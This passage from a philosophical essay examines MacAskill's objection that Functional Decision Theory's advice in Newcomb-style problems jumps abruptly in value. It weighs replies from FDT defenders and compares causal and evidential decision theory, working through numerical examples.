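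MacAskill considers whether even these predictions subjunctively depend on your decision. He replies that nobody can tell without an account of the relevant counterfactuals, and he calls FDT a promissory note for that reason. The fairy tale supports him. Demski and Heighn both defend FDT, but they disagree about whether a prediction based on nationality must be wholly independent of your choice.

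### A version that searches for dependence

In July 2026, another defender put forward a variant called pragmatic FDT. Its author agrees with MacAskill that small changes can reverse the recommendation, and even says that this can happen in several places and in both directions. The variant does not try to define when two algorithms are the same. Instead, an agent treats part of the world as tied to her decision process if she can construct and check a mapping between the two. She decides in four steps:

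1. She works out which act CDT recommends and what it is worth. This is her baseline.
2. She searches for parts of the world that are likely to mirror her own decision process.
3. For each candidate, she finds the policy that would be best if the mirror followed it too. She weights the result by the probability that the mirror is real. If it isn't, the world behaves as CDT expects.
4. She adopts the policy with the highest expected value if it beats her baseline. If none does, she does what CDT recommends.

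A gene that matches people's choices 99.9% of the time fails at the second step. The agent would need a reason to think the gene changes with her decision, and nothing she could build or test would give her one. The author suggests randomised trials as one way to tell whether a predictor tracks decisions or relies on a superficial correlation. For example, an experimenter could offer a random half of choosers a bonus for one-boxing. A simulator who included the bonus in her simulations would change her forecasts, while a gene-reader would not.

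The author then applies the theory to a range of predictors:

| Predictor | What the agent does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Goes by nationality | Two-boxes | Her choice does not determine her nationality |
| Shrewd human with good instincts | Usually two-boxes | The connection to her reasoning is real but limited |
| Full simulator | One-boxes | The simulation does whatever she does |
| Full simulator, when the agent can tell whether she is in the simulation | One-boxes if simulated, two-boxes if real | She gets the million and the extra $1,000 |

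On this account, a Scot who one-boxes against the nationality predictor overestimates how clever the predictor is. Once Scots realise this, they take both boxes and each leave with $1,001,000. Nationality would then no longer predict people's choices, and the same difficulty arose for populations of FDT agents with the gene.

The change at the top of the range differs from the kind MacAskill had in mind. Suppose the agent judges correctly whether she is in a simulation with probability *d*, and her judgement in the simulation is independent of her judgement in reality. If she one-boxes whenever she thinks she is simulated and two-boxes otherwise, the box is full with probability *d*, and she collects the extra $1,000 with probability *d*. This policy is worth *d* × $1,001,000, while always one-boxing against a perfect simulator is worth $1,000,000. The first policy is better only if *d* is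 above about 0.999. The two are worth the same at that threshold, so choosing the wrong one near it loses little. The predictor's accuracy also collapses when the agent switches policy, because the predictor expects the real agent to one-box and is nearly always wrong, whereas in a fair series the accuracy would stay the same.

### The shrewd human

The advice about the shrewd human is hard to reconcile with the theory's own rule. Suppose she is right 60% of the time about either act, and her success beyond chance comes entirely from following your reasoning. She is then equivalent to a predictor who simulates you perfectly 20% of the time and tosses a coin otherwise. ΔP is 0.2. One-boxing is worth $600,000 and two-boxing $401,000, so one-boxing is better by $199,000.

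Pragmatic FDT makes a slightly different comparison. The fourth step compares the value of one-boxing with CDT's own estimate of the value of two-boxing. If a causal decision theorist thinks the box is as likely to be full as empty, she estimates that two-boxing is worth $501,000. One-boxing is still worth $99,000 more, so the agent should one-box.

The author explains that the agent would like to one-box if the human is sharp enough to detect it and two-box otherwise, but that such a policy is hard to communicate. This doesn't justify two-boxing. If the agent can't tell how sharp the human is, she has to choose a single act, and under the third step she should weigh the possibilities by their probabilities. The author also says that the human will usually predict the two-boxing correctly, which would leave the agent with $1,000. If the prediction follows her reasoning, she would usually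 have done far better by one-boxing.

A further assumption, such as a smaller prize, might rescue the advice. If the opaque box held only $2,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time for one-boxing to be worthwhile, so a human who was right 60% of the time would not be accurate enough. But the author appeals to the limits of gut instinct, not to the size of the prize. Another possible assumption is that the human responds to your temperament or reputation, which your present choice does not affect. ΔP would then be 0 and two-boxing would be correct, but the human would no longer have the real connection to your decision process that the author gives her, and so would be no different in kind from the nationality predictor.

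The most promising assumption is that in the second step, where the agent looks for mirrors that are likely to be real, she ignores any candidate whose probability of being real is below one half. A human who follows her reasoning only 20% of the time might then never reach the third step, and the agent would two-box. This explains the advice, but it means passing up $199,000 in expected value when the connection is real. It also creates a jump in value at one half. Just below that probability, she does what CDT recommends, while just above it she one-boxes, which is worth about $750,000 against a baseline of $501,000. Without the cut-off, she would switch at a probability of 0.2%, where one-boxing and her baseline are equally good. The weighting in the third step would make a cut-off unnecessary, so the simplest correction is that she should usually one-box against the shrewd human.

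### Where dependence begins

Even without a cut-off, weighting by probability makes the value of one-boxing rise gradually only if the agent's confidence does. In MacAskill's series, she knows exactly how the box gets filled in each case. If she is certain in one case that nothing mirrors her reasoning, and certain in the next that a 99% accurate predictor does, the relative value of one-boxing jumps just as it does under ordinary FDT. Pragmatic FDT therefore keeps the jump, and the defence given for it is that the theory is correctly detecting a link that the agent can use.

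Heighn's denial that there is a jump has the same problem. Heighn two-boxes when S alone fills the box and one-boxes when a predictor simulates the agent, and MacAskill's second series connects those cases by small steps. Calling the relevant property "dependence" instead of "agency" doesn't remove the switch from two-boxing to one-boxing. The transition could be smoother only if dependence can be partial or some cases have no definite answer.

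Still, moving the jump helps the defender. It seems arbitrary for your choice to depend on whether a person or a switch puts the money in the box, but less arbitrary for it to depend on whether the contents depend on your reasoning. Imagine a machine that contains both a gene test and a working simulation of you, with a small relay that determines which one controls the box. An FDT agent who knows the relay's position has a clear reason to one-box if the simulation controls the box and to two-box if the gene test does, even if the two positions are only a millimetre apart. A critic who says that no change so small could matter is rejecting FDT's view of simulators, not exposing a problem with where its boundary lies.

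MacAskill's series has no relay, however. S grows gradually more complicated, and no single addition obviously connects your reasoning to the box. A defender who says that one of the additions creates the dependence has to explain why that one does and the one before it did not. Neither Heighn nor Vaniver offers a rule for identifying it. If the contents of the box match people's choices 99% of the time throughout, that single addition raises the value of one-boxing relative to two-boxing by $980,000.

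## The reply that every maximising theory switches suddenly

A defender of FDT can also accept that its advice changes suddenly but deny that this counts against it. Three commenters on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* took this position in 2019, arguing that any theory that tells you to pick the best option will sometimes reverse its advice after a tiny change, because a tiny change can make a different option the best one.

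Vaniver argues that picking the largest or smallest of several continuous quantities can produce sudden changes. Suppose that hotel B costs $100 a night, hotel A costs $110, and you care only about the price. If hotel A lowers its price one cent at a time, you keep choosing hotel B until A's price drops below $100, and then you switch. Vaniver thinks insurance is a closer analogy. As the probability of a loss rises smoothly, you switch at some point from declining the insurance to buying it.

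Abram Demski asks whether expected utility theory as a whole has this problem. If one act has an expected value of 0.999 and another has 1, you should choose the second, yet a very small change could make the first better. Demski thinks CDT's advice can change just as suddenly when an agent's uncertainty about the causal structure shifts a little. He concludes that MacAskill's complaint has nothing to do with discontinuity, unless MacAskill finds CDT and EDT similarly implausible.

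Another commenter applies the point to Newcomb's problem itself. Suppose you don't know whether you are in a lesion case or facing a real predictor. As the probability of the lesion case rises from 0 to 1, the expected utility of one-boxing falls and that of two-boxing rises. The best act switches from one-boxing to two-boxing at the probability where the two utilities are equal.

### How much is at stake at the switch

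MacAskill's argument depends on the premise that a tiny change can't alter which act is rational. These examples show that the premise is false, since a two-cent price cut can alter which hotel you should choose. The commenters didn't misread MacAskill, because he objected to a change in the recommendation itself.

But very little is at stake when the recommendation changes in these examples. Suppose that insurance costs $100 and covers a loss of $10,000, and that you care only about expected money. The expected gain from buying it is $10,000 times the probability of the loss, minus $100, so the recommendation switches at a probability of 0.01. Insuring has an expected gain of $1 at 0.0101 and an expected loss of $1 at 0.0099. If you misjudge the probability slightly, you therefore lose almost nothing in expectation.

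This is a threshold switch, meaning that the recommended act changes at a point where the two acts are equally good. FDT also has uncontroversial threshold switches. As a simulator's accuracy falls, FDT, like EDT, changes from one-boxing to two-boxing at 50.05%, where the two are equally good. But if nothing lies between mere correlation and full dependence, FDT's recommendation in MacAskill's series changes because of a value jump.

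| Case | Tiny change | Advantage of the new choice before the change | Advantage after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | A's price falls from $100.01 to $99.99 | −$0.01 | +$0.01 |
| Insurance | The probability of a loss rises from 0.0099 to 0.0101 | −$1 | +$1 |
| MacAskill's series | S gains one cell | −$1,000 | +$979,000 |

None of the three commenters distinguishes the two kinds of switch. MacAskill doesn't either, although he asks why it should make "such a big difference" whether S's influence passes through an agent. The hotel and insurance examples don't involve a difference that large.

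The critic can therefore repair the argument by weakening the premise that a tiny change in the process can't alter which act is rational. She can claim only that such a change can't greatly alter how much better one act is than the other, as long as the payoffs and the accuracy stay the same. The commenters' examples are all compatible with this claim.

With the original premise, the critic only needed to know what FDT recommends at the two ends of the series. With the weaker premise, however, the critic must also show that the relative value of one-boxing rises by $980,000 all at once. If the series has a million steps and each adds 98 cents, then no step makes a large difference and FDT can be right at both ends. MacAskill assumes a sudden increase when he says that there will be a sharp jump, but a defender who thinks that dependence can be partial would dispute it.

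### Why continuity allows one and excludes the other

Berge's maximum theorem, a standard result in mathematical economics, makes the difference precise. It concerns an agent who picks the best option from a set as circumstances vary. Suppose the value of each option varies continuously with the circumstances, and the set of options is compact (closed and bounded, if the options are numbers) and also varies continuously. Then the value of the best option varies continuously too. Which option is best may change suddenly, but where it does, the old and new options are equally good.

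In Newcomb's problem the options are always the same two acts, so the condition on the set of options holds automatically. If the value of each act varies continuously, so does the difference between their values, which can't change sign without passing through zero. One act can therefore overtake the other only at a point where they are tied, and the difference must be small close to that point. So continuous values allow threshold switches but not value jumps.

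Vaniver's general claim was about continuous quantities, so it falls under this theorem and explains only threshold switches. The prizes in MacAskill's series are fixed, so under FDT the advantage of one-boxing varies continuously only if ΔP does. If ΔP is 0 for one version of S and 0.98 for the next, the advantage itself jumps before the agent compares her options, so her choosing the better one doesn't explain the jump.

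The jump also affects what the whole game is worth to her. Suppose again that half of all people carry the gene and that she doesn't know whether she does. Just short of the line, her best option is two-boxing, worth $501,000, and just past it, her best option is one-boxing, worth $990,000. FDT therefore implies that, before the box is filled, she should be willing to pay up to $489,000 for one more cell in S. By contrast, someone choosing whether to insure would pay at most $1 to reduce the probability of a loss from 0.0101 to 0.0099.

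A critic can't rest the objection on strict continuity, because the hotel's price moves in cents, and cells come in whole numbers, so no series of physical processes built from them is strictly continuous either. The objection depends on whether the change in value shrinks along with the steps. Halving the steps in the probability of a loss halves the change in the value of insuring at each step. But if dependence is all or nothing, one step in MacAskill's series still adds $980,000, however small the steps are.

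### Value jumps in ordinary life

A jump in value isn't in itself a sign of irrationality. *The Smooth Value of Lumpy Goods*, an essay on the legal scholar Lee Anne Fennell's *Slices and Lumps*, describes step-function preferences, where having more of a good adds nothing to your utility until the quantity reaches a cutoff, at which point your utility jumps. If a climber is stranded 20 metres below you, a 19.99-metre rope is no use to him, but a 20-metre rope saves his life. You should value the two ropes very differently, although their lengths differ by only a centimetre.

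This example helps the defender more than the hotels do, because the stakes are high on one side of the cutoff. But at 20 metres the climber can reach the rope, so the outcome and the payoff both change, whereas in MacAskill's series only ΔP changes. A defender can say that the extra cell makes the box's contents start to depend on your reasoning, and that this matters as much as whether the rope reaches. That would be a good enough reason if the dependence began at a definite cell, as reaching the climber begins at a definite length.

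Uncertainty also makes the value you should place on the rope rise gradually with its length. If you think the climber is equally likely to be at any depth between 15 and 25 metres, each extra centimetre of rope within that range raises the chance of saving him by only a tenth of a percentage point. You know there is a cutoff, but since you don't know where it is, no centimetre is worth much more than its neighbours.

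### An agent who is unsure where the line lies

The same thing happens to an FDT agent who isn't sure whether the contents of the box depend on her algorithm. Let *q* be her credence that they do, and keep the accuracy at 99%. If they do, one-boxing is better by $979,000, and if they don't, it is worse by $1,000. So:

Advantage of one-boxing = 979,000 × q − 1,000 × (1 − q) = 980,000 × q − 1,000

This is zero when *q* is 1/980, or about 0.00102. If half of all people carry the gene, each act is then worth $500,500.

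| Credence that the box depends on her algorithm | Advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|
| 0 | −$1,000 |
| 0.001 | −$20 |
| 0.0011 | +$78 |
| 0.01 | +$8,800 |
| 0.5 | +$489,000 |
| 1 | +$979,000 |

The advantage rises linearly with *q*, so her choice switches at a threshold without any jump in value. The commenter who mixed the lesion case with Newcomb's problem was right about that. But the agent in that example doesn't know which process filled the box, whereas MacAskill's agent does.

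She might know how the box gets filled, down to every cell in S, and still have no idea whether S is complex enough for its output to depend on her algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares take the graph as given, so FDT has no rule for this kind of uncertainty. The obvious extension is to give each possible graph a probability and average over them, much as pragmatic FDT weights each possible mirror by the probability that it is real. But this is an extra assumption, because she is uncertain about how to apply her own theory, not about what has happened in the world.

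Suppose she makes this assumption and considers a series of a million versions of S, each with one more cell than the last. She is certain that dependence begins at one of them and thinks each is equally likely to be the one. Each extra cell then raises *q* by one in a million and the advantage of one-boxing by 98 cents. She starts by two-boxing and switches at the 1,021st version, where one-boxing is better by less than a dollar. The dependence may still be all or nothing, but no single cell makes much difference to what she should do.

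She wouldn't pay much to find out where the line is, either, because the information is worth less than $1,000 to her in expectation. If *q* is above 1/980, she will one-box without it, and it could gain her at most the extra $1,000. If *q* is below 1/980, she will two-box without it, and there is less than one chance in 980 that it would earn her $979,000.

However, she one-boxes in almost the whole series, including many cases where S is barely more complicated than a gene. When the prize is a thousand times larger than the sure payment, even a slight suspicion of dependence makes FDT agree with EDT. The smoking lesion has the same stakes, so an FDT agent should smoke only if she is about 99.9% sure that the lesion doesn't depend on her algorithm, leaving aside her uncertainty about whether she enjoys smoking.

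She might well be that sure about a lesion, but it is harder to be that sure about the predictor who goes by nationality, given Demski's suggestion that her algorithm might have something in common with those of her compatriots. She should one-box if she thinks there is more than one chance in a thousand that a different output from her algorithm would have changed the prediction in her favour. Vaniver and Heighn advise two-boxing in that case, which on these numbers requires near certainty that the prediction would not have changed in this way. Two-boxing requires much less certainty when the prize is smaller. With $2,000 in the opaque box, as in Bentham's Bulldog's version of the problem, one-boxing is better only when *q* is above about 0.51.

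### An agent who knows the facts

What you ought to do given your information can differ from what you ought to do given all the facts. If your house is going to burn down this year, you would be $9,900 better off with the $100 insurance policy. If it isn't, you would be $100 worse off. Whether it burns down could depend on whether a spark lands on the hearth or the carpet. So, given all the facts, a tiny physical change can shift even the value of insurance by $10,000. A defender of FDT might say that the jump in MacAskill's series is no stranger.

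The comparison doesn't quite work, because the spark burns the house down, whereas the extra cell needn't change what is in anyone's box. MacAskill's agent also can't know literally all the facts, or she would know whether the box was full and would be facing the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. In his series, she knows exactly how the box gets filled but not what is in it, so FDT still has to tell her the expected value of each act. If she also knows where dependence begins, her *q* is 0 in one case and 1 in the next, and the value jump returns in full.

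A defender might reply that no actual agent is in this position, because nobody has a rule for finding the line. Whether this is a good reply depends on what FDT is supposed to do. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* distinguishes a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure, using chess as an example. The criterion for winning is checkmating the other player's king, but a player who wants to win does better with a procedure based on rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. MacAskill thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which decision procedure is best for an agent to run, while CDT and EDT are criteria of rightness that assess acts directly.

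If FDT is only a procedure for people who can't locate the line, the jump may never affect their deliberations. But then FDT isn't a direct rival to CDT and EDT, as MacAskill points out, and its defenders usually want it to be one. Demski suggests that FDT can be understood as directly evaluating the output of an algorithm on given inputs. On that reading, the relative value of the two outputs jumps at the line for an agent who knows the graph. FDT's defenders can't dismiss this agent as imaginary, because they rely on what people think about Newcomb's predictor, who is also imaginary.

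A more promising defence questions the intuition behind the objection. People considering MacAskill's series can't tell where dependence begins, and for someone in that position one more cell should make almost no difference, even according to FDT. Their intuition that it can't matter much may therefore be correct about them but weak evidence about an agent who knows where dependence begins. The machine with the relay supports this explanation, because the jump there doesn't seem strange if you accept FDT's advice about simulators.

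This weakens the objection, but MacAskill has an answer. You can imagine knowing how each cell in S affects the others and how the whole cluster responds to every kind of brain, and still seeing no reason to treat one cell as worth $980,000. Anything you still don't know must be a further fact about which physical processes depend on your algorithm.

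## Whether causal and evidential decision theory avoid the jump

CDT also distinguishes between processes that match your choices equally well, based on whether your act causes them. Abram Demski used this point in reply to MacAskill. If it is implausible that a tiny physical change could reverse FDT's recommendation, Demski asked, isn't it just as implausible that one could reverse CDT's by altering the problem's causal structure?

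In Demski's example, a coin determines which of two causal structures holds. Under CDT, the value of one-boxing rises gradually with the probability that your act influences the box, and only the recommended act switches, when that probability crosses a threshold. For a counterpart to MacAskill's series, the agent must know the causal structure, and that structure must change within the series.

### A second simulation or a camera

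The defender who proposed pragmatic FDT describes a better case. You lock in your choice before the predictor runs her simulation of you, perhaps for the second time, and fills the box according to the result. This is still Newcomb's problem by Lewis's standard, which allows the prediction to come after the choice as long as you can't affect the prediction. You can't affect the simulation, because it starts from earlier facts about you and doesn't take your button press as an input. CDT therefore recommends two-boxing.

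Suppose we replace the re-run with a camera that records which button you pressed. Your act causes what the camera records, so CDT recommends one-boxing. Suppose also that the camera misreads 1% of presses, so that it matches your choice as often as the re-run does. If their errors are independent, the camera and the re-run agree with each other 98% of the time.

| What fills the box (99% match throughout) | ΔP under EDT | ΔP under CDT | ΔP under FDT |
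|---|---|---|---|
| A gene that trips a switch | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| A simulation run before you choose | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| The same simulation run after you choose | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| A camera that watches you choose | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Under CDT, replacing the re-run with the camera raises the advantage of one-boxing from −$1,000 to $979,000. FDT has no jump there, but it has one of the same size, $980,000, between the gene and the simulation, where CDT has none.

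A CDT agent could see the early simulation, the re-run and the camera agree in a thousand trials and still treat them differently when she deliberates. When she supposes pressing the other button, the camera's record changes but the two simulations don't. She expects all three to agree about whatever she actually does, but she doesn't assume that agreement when she supposes acting differently.

Small steps can also connect these cases. Suppose a scanner copies the state of your brain, and a computer works out from the copy which button you will press. In the first case, the scan happens ten seconds before you choose. Each subsequent case moves it a microsecond later, until it captures your finger on the button. The accuracy stays at 99%. CDT recommends two-boxing if the scan comes before your choice and one-boxing if it comes after, so if choices are instantaneous, one microsecond is worth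 $980,000. FDT recommends one-boxing throughout, provided the computer follows your reasoning from the scan to its conclusion. Demski was therefore right about CDT, although the coin example doesn't show it.

### What a causal theorist can reply

Choices probably aren't instantaneous. If yours takes half a second, a scan halfway through will capture only part of the activity that makes up the choice. Choosing differently would then have changed the computer's answer in some cases but not in others. CDT can represent this with an intermediate ΔP, since P(s | do(Act = a)) can take any value from 0 to 1. If the influence grew evenly over the half-second, each microsecond would add only about $1.96 to the advantage of one-boxing.

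This reply removes the jump from the scanner series but not from every series. A critic can wire the camera and the re-run to a relay, so that your act has either its full influence or none. But a causal theorist can accept that jump, because moving the relay changes what your act brings about.

She can also explain why that should matter to you. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2023) gives the example of a Rolex. Learning that you own one is good evidence that you are rich, since mostly rich people buy them, but buying one makes you poorer. Someone who wants to be rich and doesn't know her own bank balance has a reason not to buy the watch, even though buying it would be good news. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* builds a similar thought into a rule. You judge an option by the probability of a good outcome in possible worlds where you take it and everything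 your decision doesn't causally affect is as it actually is.

An experiment can also show the difference. If a device swaps some button presses at random after people have decided, the camera will follow the swapped presses, while the re-run will follow what people decided. An evidential decision theorist and an FDT adherent would both accept this result, even if they disagreed about its relevance to the choice.

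A defender of FDT can say some of the same things about dependence. Leslie (1991) imagines a double in another half of the universe who is certain to throw a stone if Leslie throws one. If Leslie wants a bird killed there, he only has to throw a stone in the right way here. He calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it as good as true causation for making sure things get done. On that view, dependence matters for the same practical reason as causation, and a relay that connects a simulation of you to the box changes what you can get done.

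FDT has more trouble matching the causal theorist's experiment. The defender of pragmatic FDT proposes offering a random half of choosers a bonus for one-boxing, which would distinguish a simulator from a gene-reader. But a causal theorist will point out that the bonus influenced both the chooser and the simulation, so their agreement afterwards shows only that they had a common cause. An experimenter can change a button press without changing anything before it, but nobody can change a function's output while keeping its inputs and definition the same.

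Demski doubts that this makes dependence harder to learn about. A robot that repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to conclude that it controls the simulation than to work out that they run on separate computers and don't influence each other. That seems a plausible prediction of what a simple learner would conclude, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is correct. Demski also concedes that a learner might arrive at such a structure by unprincipled accident.

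CDT has difficulties of its own with suppositions, at least in a deterministic world. Fusco discusses a dilemma due to the philosophers Arif Ahmed and Adam Elga. You are confident in a theory of deterministic laws, and you can raise your hand to bet on it or keep your hand down to bet against it. Raising it seems right. In a companion problem, raising your hand corresponds to one-boxing, and you get the million if the distant past was such that, under those laws, you would raise it. A causal theorist wants to keep her hand down in this second problem. Elga proved that a causal theorist can't reach both verdicts from the same probabilities if her suppositions always give zero probability to acts that the laws and the past together rule out. Fusco replies that the theorist's probabilities shift as she deliberates, and shift differently in the two problems, so the proof doesn't rule out her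 reaching both verdicts.

Demski once argued for a more general parity. If physics is mathematics, then suppositions about physical events are suppositions about mathematical facts, and CDT needs logical counterfactuals as much as FDT does. A commenter answered that a model of a physical system already specifies what would follow if you suddenly changed its state. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument. CDT therefore keeps one advantage, because a causal theorist can often say how much influence an act has without first deciding how much that influence ought to count.

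### Why EDT has no jump in these series

EDT's ΔP depends only on the correlation between your choice and the contents of the box. If they match 99% of the time, ΔP is the same whether a gene, a clerk, a cluster of cells or a camera determines the contents. If the accuracy varies, ΔP varies smoothly with it. Raising the accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point adds $200 to the advantage of one-boxing, and raising it by half as much adds $100.

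Lewis had already described a version of MacAskill's ignorant clerk in 1979. He imagined people who decide whether to put the million in the box based on the outcome of a process, but who don't think of that outcome as a prediction. He said this makes no difference to the decision problem. He also allowed a replica of you to be made of flesh and blood, bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. Causal and evidential theorists can both accept all of this.

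A jump might also occur where a very reliable predictor becomes infallible. *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick 1969) describes a being whose prediction is "almost certainly" correct. Someone might two-box against such a being but one-box if the prediction were certain to be correct. This combination is attractive because, if the predictor can't be wrong, nobody can leave with $1,001,000 or with nothing, so you seem to be choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000.

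But the combination would produce a value jump. If you use CDT's ΔP for every fallible predictor and EDT's for an infallible one, the advantage of one-boxing rises from −$1,000 when the predictor errs once in a billion predictions to $999,000 when she never errs. Neither theory alone has this jump. Eliminating the one-in-a-billion chance of error raises the advantage of one-boxing by a fifth of a cent under EDT and leaves CDT's ΔP at 0. Lewis would take the thousand "no matter how reliable the predictive process may be", and Fusco allows the predictor's error rate to be exactly zero and still keeps CDT's advice.

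Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, suggests one reason why the predictor's reliability affects people's intuitions. Suppose the box is empty, and we ask what would happen if you took it alone. The natural answer is that you would get an empty box. But when the predictor is highly reliable, people can also hear the question in a "backtracking" sense, in which choosing differently would mean she had predicted differently, so you would get the million. Schwarz credits this point to Terry Horgan and adds that the ordinary reading is much more salient when the predictor is less reliable. If so, certainty may seem special because it makes the backtracking reading easier to hear, not because it changes what you should do.

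### What EDT pays for its continuity

EDT avoids the jump because it treats the gene and the simulator alike, but the drawback is its usual advice not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. Its advice about the Rolex would be just as odd if you had no other evidence about your wealth. Buying the watch could be worthwhile because it is a sign that your bank balance is large, even though the purchase lowers that balance. Defenders of EDT often answer that real agents do have other evidence, such as their desire for the watch, which removes the correlation before they act. That answer makes the advice sensible in many realistic cases, but it relies on agents knowing their own motives well.

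Nozick raised the underlying difficulty for one-boxers by comparing Newcomb's problem with two other examples, one about a vaccine and one about two brothers. He thought it clear that correlation should not override the dominance argument in those examples, and he asked what difference justifies following the argument there but not in Newcomb's problem.

EDT distinguishes between cases only by their probabilities. According to FDT, the prediction depends on your algorithm and the other correlations don't. Any theory that draws this kind of distinction treats two equally correlated processes differently, so a critic can try to build a series of small steps from one to the other. Someone who wants to smoke in the lesion problem and one-box against a simulator can't avoid this by making the theory depend on correlation alone, so she has to explain what happens at the steps in between.

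EDT can also fail to evaluate an option when an agent already knows she won't take it. A conditional probability is usually defined as the probability of both events divided by the probability of the condition. If an agent is certain that she will one-box, the probability that she two-boxes is zero, so the probability of a full box given that she two-boxes is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Fusco notes that some treatments extend the definition to such cases. Demski, in a comment under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, considers the problem serious for agents that are computer programs and can prove too much about their own actions.

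The difficulty begins before she is completely certain. Suppose she is almost sure she will decide to one-box, but she might still press the other button. She might change her mind, which the predictor would have foreseen 99% of the time. Or her hand might slip, which the predictor would not have foreseen, so the box would still be full 99% of the time. The chance of a slip is one in a billion.

| Chance that she changes her mind | ΔP under EDT | Advantage of one-boxing |
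|---|---|---|
| One in a million | about 0.979 | about $978,000 |
| One in a billion | 0.49 | $489,000 |
| One in a trillion | about 0.00098 | about −$21 |

Pressing the two-box button would almost certainly mean in the top row that she had changed her mind, which would be very bad news, but in the bottom row that her hand had slipped, which would be hardly any news. From the top row to the bottom, her confidence about what she will do rises by less than one part in a million, while the value of one-boxing falls by about $978,000.

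The advantage passes through every value in between, so strictly speaking this isn't a value jump, and it results from a change in her evidence, not in the process that fills the box. It doesn't help revive MacAskill's objection against EDT. But it does mean an evidential theorist can't claim that tiny changes never matter much. She needs an account of what an agent should suppose about an act the agent is nearly sure she won't perform, and the advice can depend heavily on that account.

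### Judging acts and dispositions separately

MacAskill thinks a causal theorist can have most of what makes FDT attractive without the jump. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he proposes applying expected utility to anything one might evaluate, including acts, characters and rules. The right act or character is then the one with the highest expected utility. He calls the causal version global CDT. In a prisoner's dilemma, it can imply that defecting is the right act but that it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates, for instance because other people can tell what you are like and treat you accordingly.

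CDT recommends two-boxing throughout MacAskill's series, because once the box is full or empty its ΔP is 0, whether S is a gene or a simulator. But its verdict on the disposition to one-box depends on what S is. Suppose you become a committed one-boxer a year before S determines the box's contents. If S is a gene, the commitment doesn't change it, so you lose $1,000. A simulator would detect the commitment, which makes it worth $979,000.

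But unlike FDT, global CDT needs only ordinary causal facts to describe the cases in between. An experimenter could train a random half of her volunteers to one-box and the other half to two-box, let S fill the boxes, and compare how many are full in each group. If a cluster of cells responded to some of the traits the training altered, she might find a difference of 20 percentage points. ΔP for the disposition would then be 0.2, and its advantage would be $199,000. If one extra cell raised the difference from zero to 98 points, she could find out which cell it was and what it connected.

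A drawback of global CDT is that its verdicts on acts and dispositions can conflict. A person with the best disposition will one-box against a simulator, and global CDT implies that her act is wrong. MacAskill doesn't regard this as a contradiction, because he judges the act irrational but the disposition behind it rational. Demski replies that careful distinctions between levels don't remove the tension. The best procedure should recommend the best policy, which should consist of the best acts, and a causal theorist who could choose a procedure for later problems would often choose FDT over her own theory.

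Demski also suggests having global CDT evaluate the output of an algorithm on given inputs. If changing that output would change what a predictor running the same algorithm does, global CDT endorses the output that FDT recommends. But this brings back the question of which predictors run the same algorithm, and the jump that comes with it. Global CDT avoids the jump only if it evaluates nothing beyond what an agent or her trainers can change by ordinary means.

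Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, would instead change what the agent wants. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, two clones get one year each if both stay silent and five years each if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Suppose each cares as much about the other's sentence as about her own. If the other stays silent, staying silent means two years in total and confessing means ten. If the other confesses, the total is ten either way. A causal theorist who cares about both sentences equally therefore does at least as well by staying silent, whatever the other does.

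Her reason doesn't involve algorithms, so it stays the same if a near-copy or a stranger replaces her clone, as long as she cares about them equally. That removes the jump from the series of copies. It doesn't help in Newcomb's problem, where no other prisoner's welfare is at stake. Schwarz accepts that his caring agent would still two-box there, and thinks such situations practically never arise in worlds like ours.

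### Commitment theory

In July 2026, another writer proposed keeping FDT's advice but presenting it as an account of which commitments an agent should make, called "commitment theory", rather than as a theory of rational choice. The standard illustration is Parfit's hitchhiker. You are dying in the desert, and a driver who is nearly perfect at predicting people will take you to town only if he predicts that you will pay him $1,000 once you are there. Paying gains you nothing once you are in town, but you would gladly have committed to it beforehand, since the commitment would have saved your life.

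The theory generalises this into a "great commitment", which you can make today, to always do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. The writer believes that this yields the same concrete recommendations as FDT without having to call the recommended acts rational. Decision theory would study which acts are rational, while commitment theory would study how to bind your future self to acts that may not be. Global CDT is similar, but it evaluates characters, rules and dispositions separately, and the writer prefers a single principle.

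This blocks MacAskill's argument as he stated it. His premise was that a tiny change in S can't alter which act is rational, and commitment theory is not a theory of which act is rational. A causal theorist can two-box in principle, make the great commitment, and then one-box against simulators because she is bound to. If she makes the commitment before S examines her, its value jumps for the same causal reason that a disposition's value jumps under global CDT.

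The explanation is less complete when S examined her before she committed, because her commitment can't have caused that prediction. If it covers only later predictions, she will sometimes two-box where FDT recommends one-boxing, and a scan taken just after the commitment will be worth $980,000 more to one-boxers than one taken just before. If it also covers earlier predictions, she must ask whether those predictions would have been different had she always been committed. The writer thinks earlier predictions rarely matter in practice, because nobody has been predicting people closely enough to tell someone who will make the great commitment from someone who already follows FDT.

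Near-copies are still a problem. The writer acknowledges that an agent facing someone similar but not identical to her needs the right counterfactuals to decide what to commit to, and treats this as a separate question on which causal and evidential theorists can differ. If a commitment theorist uses FDT's notion of dependence, her view also has the jump between a partner who depends on her algorithm and one who only makes the same choices. Using conditional probabilities instead, which the writer suspects would work, removes the jump but makes her commitments depend on correlations that a causal theorist would ignore.

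## Whether dependence can come in degrees

If S could depend on your algorithm to varying degrees, ΔP would rise from 0 to 0.98 as the dependence increased. The values FDT assigns would then change gradually instead of jumping, and its recommendation would switch when ΔP crossed a threshold. To get this result, a defender of FDT has to say what it means for a process to depend partly on your algorithm.

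### A tenth of the Scots

Demski's fairy tale is a simple case. Suppose that the tenth of Scots who read it would all choose as you do, whatever your algorithm outputs, and that the tale makes no difference to the rest. The predictor picks a Scot at random, finds out what that Scot would do, and predicts that you will do the same. The predictor has a 10% chance of picking a reader, so ΔP is 0.1 and one-boxing is better by $99,000.

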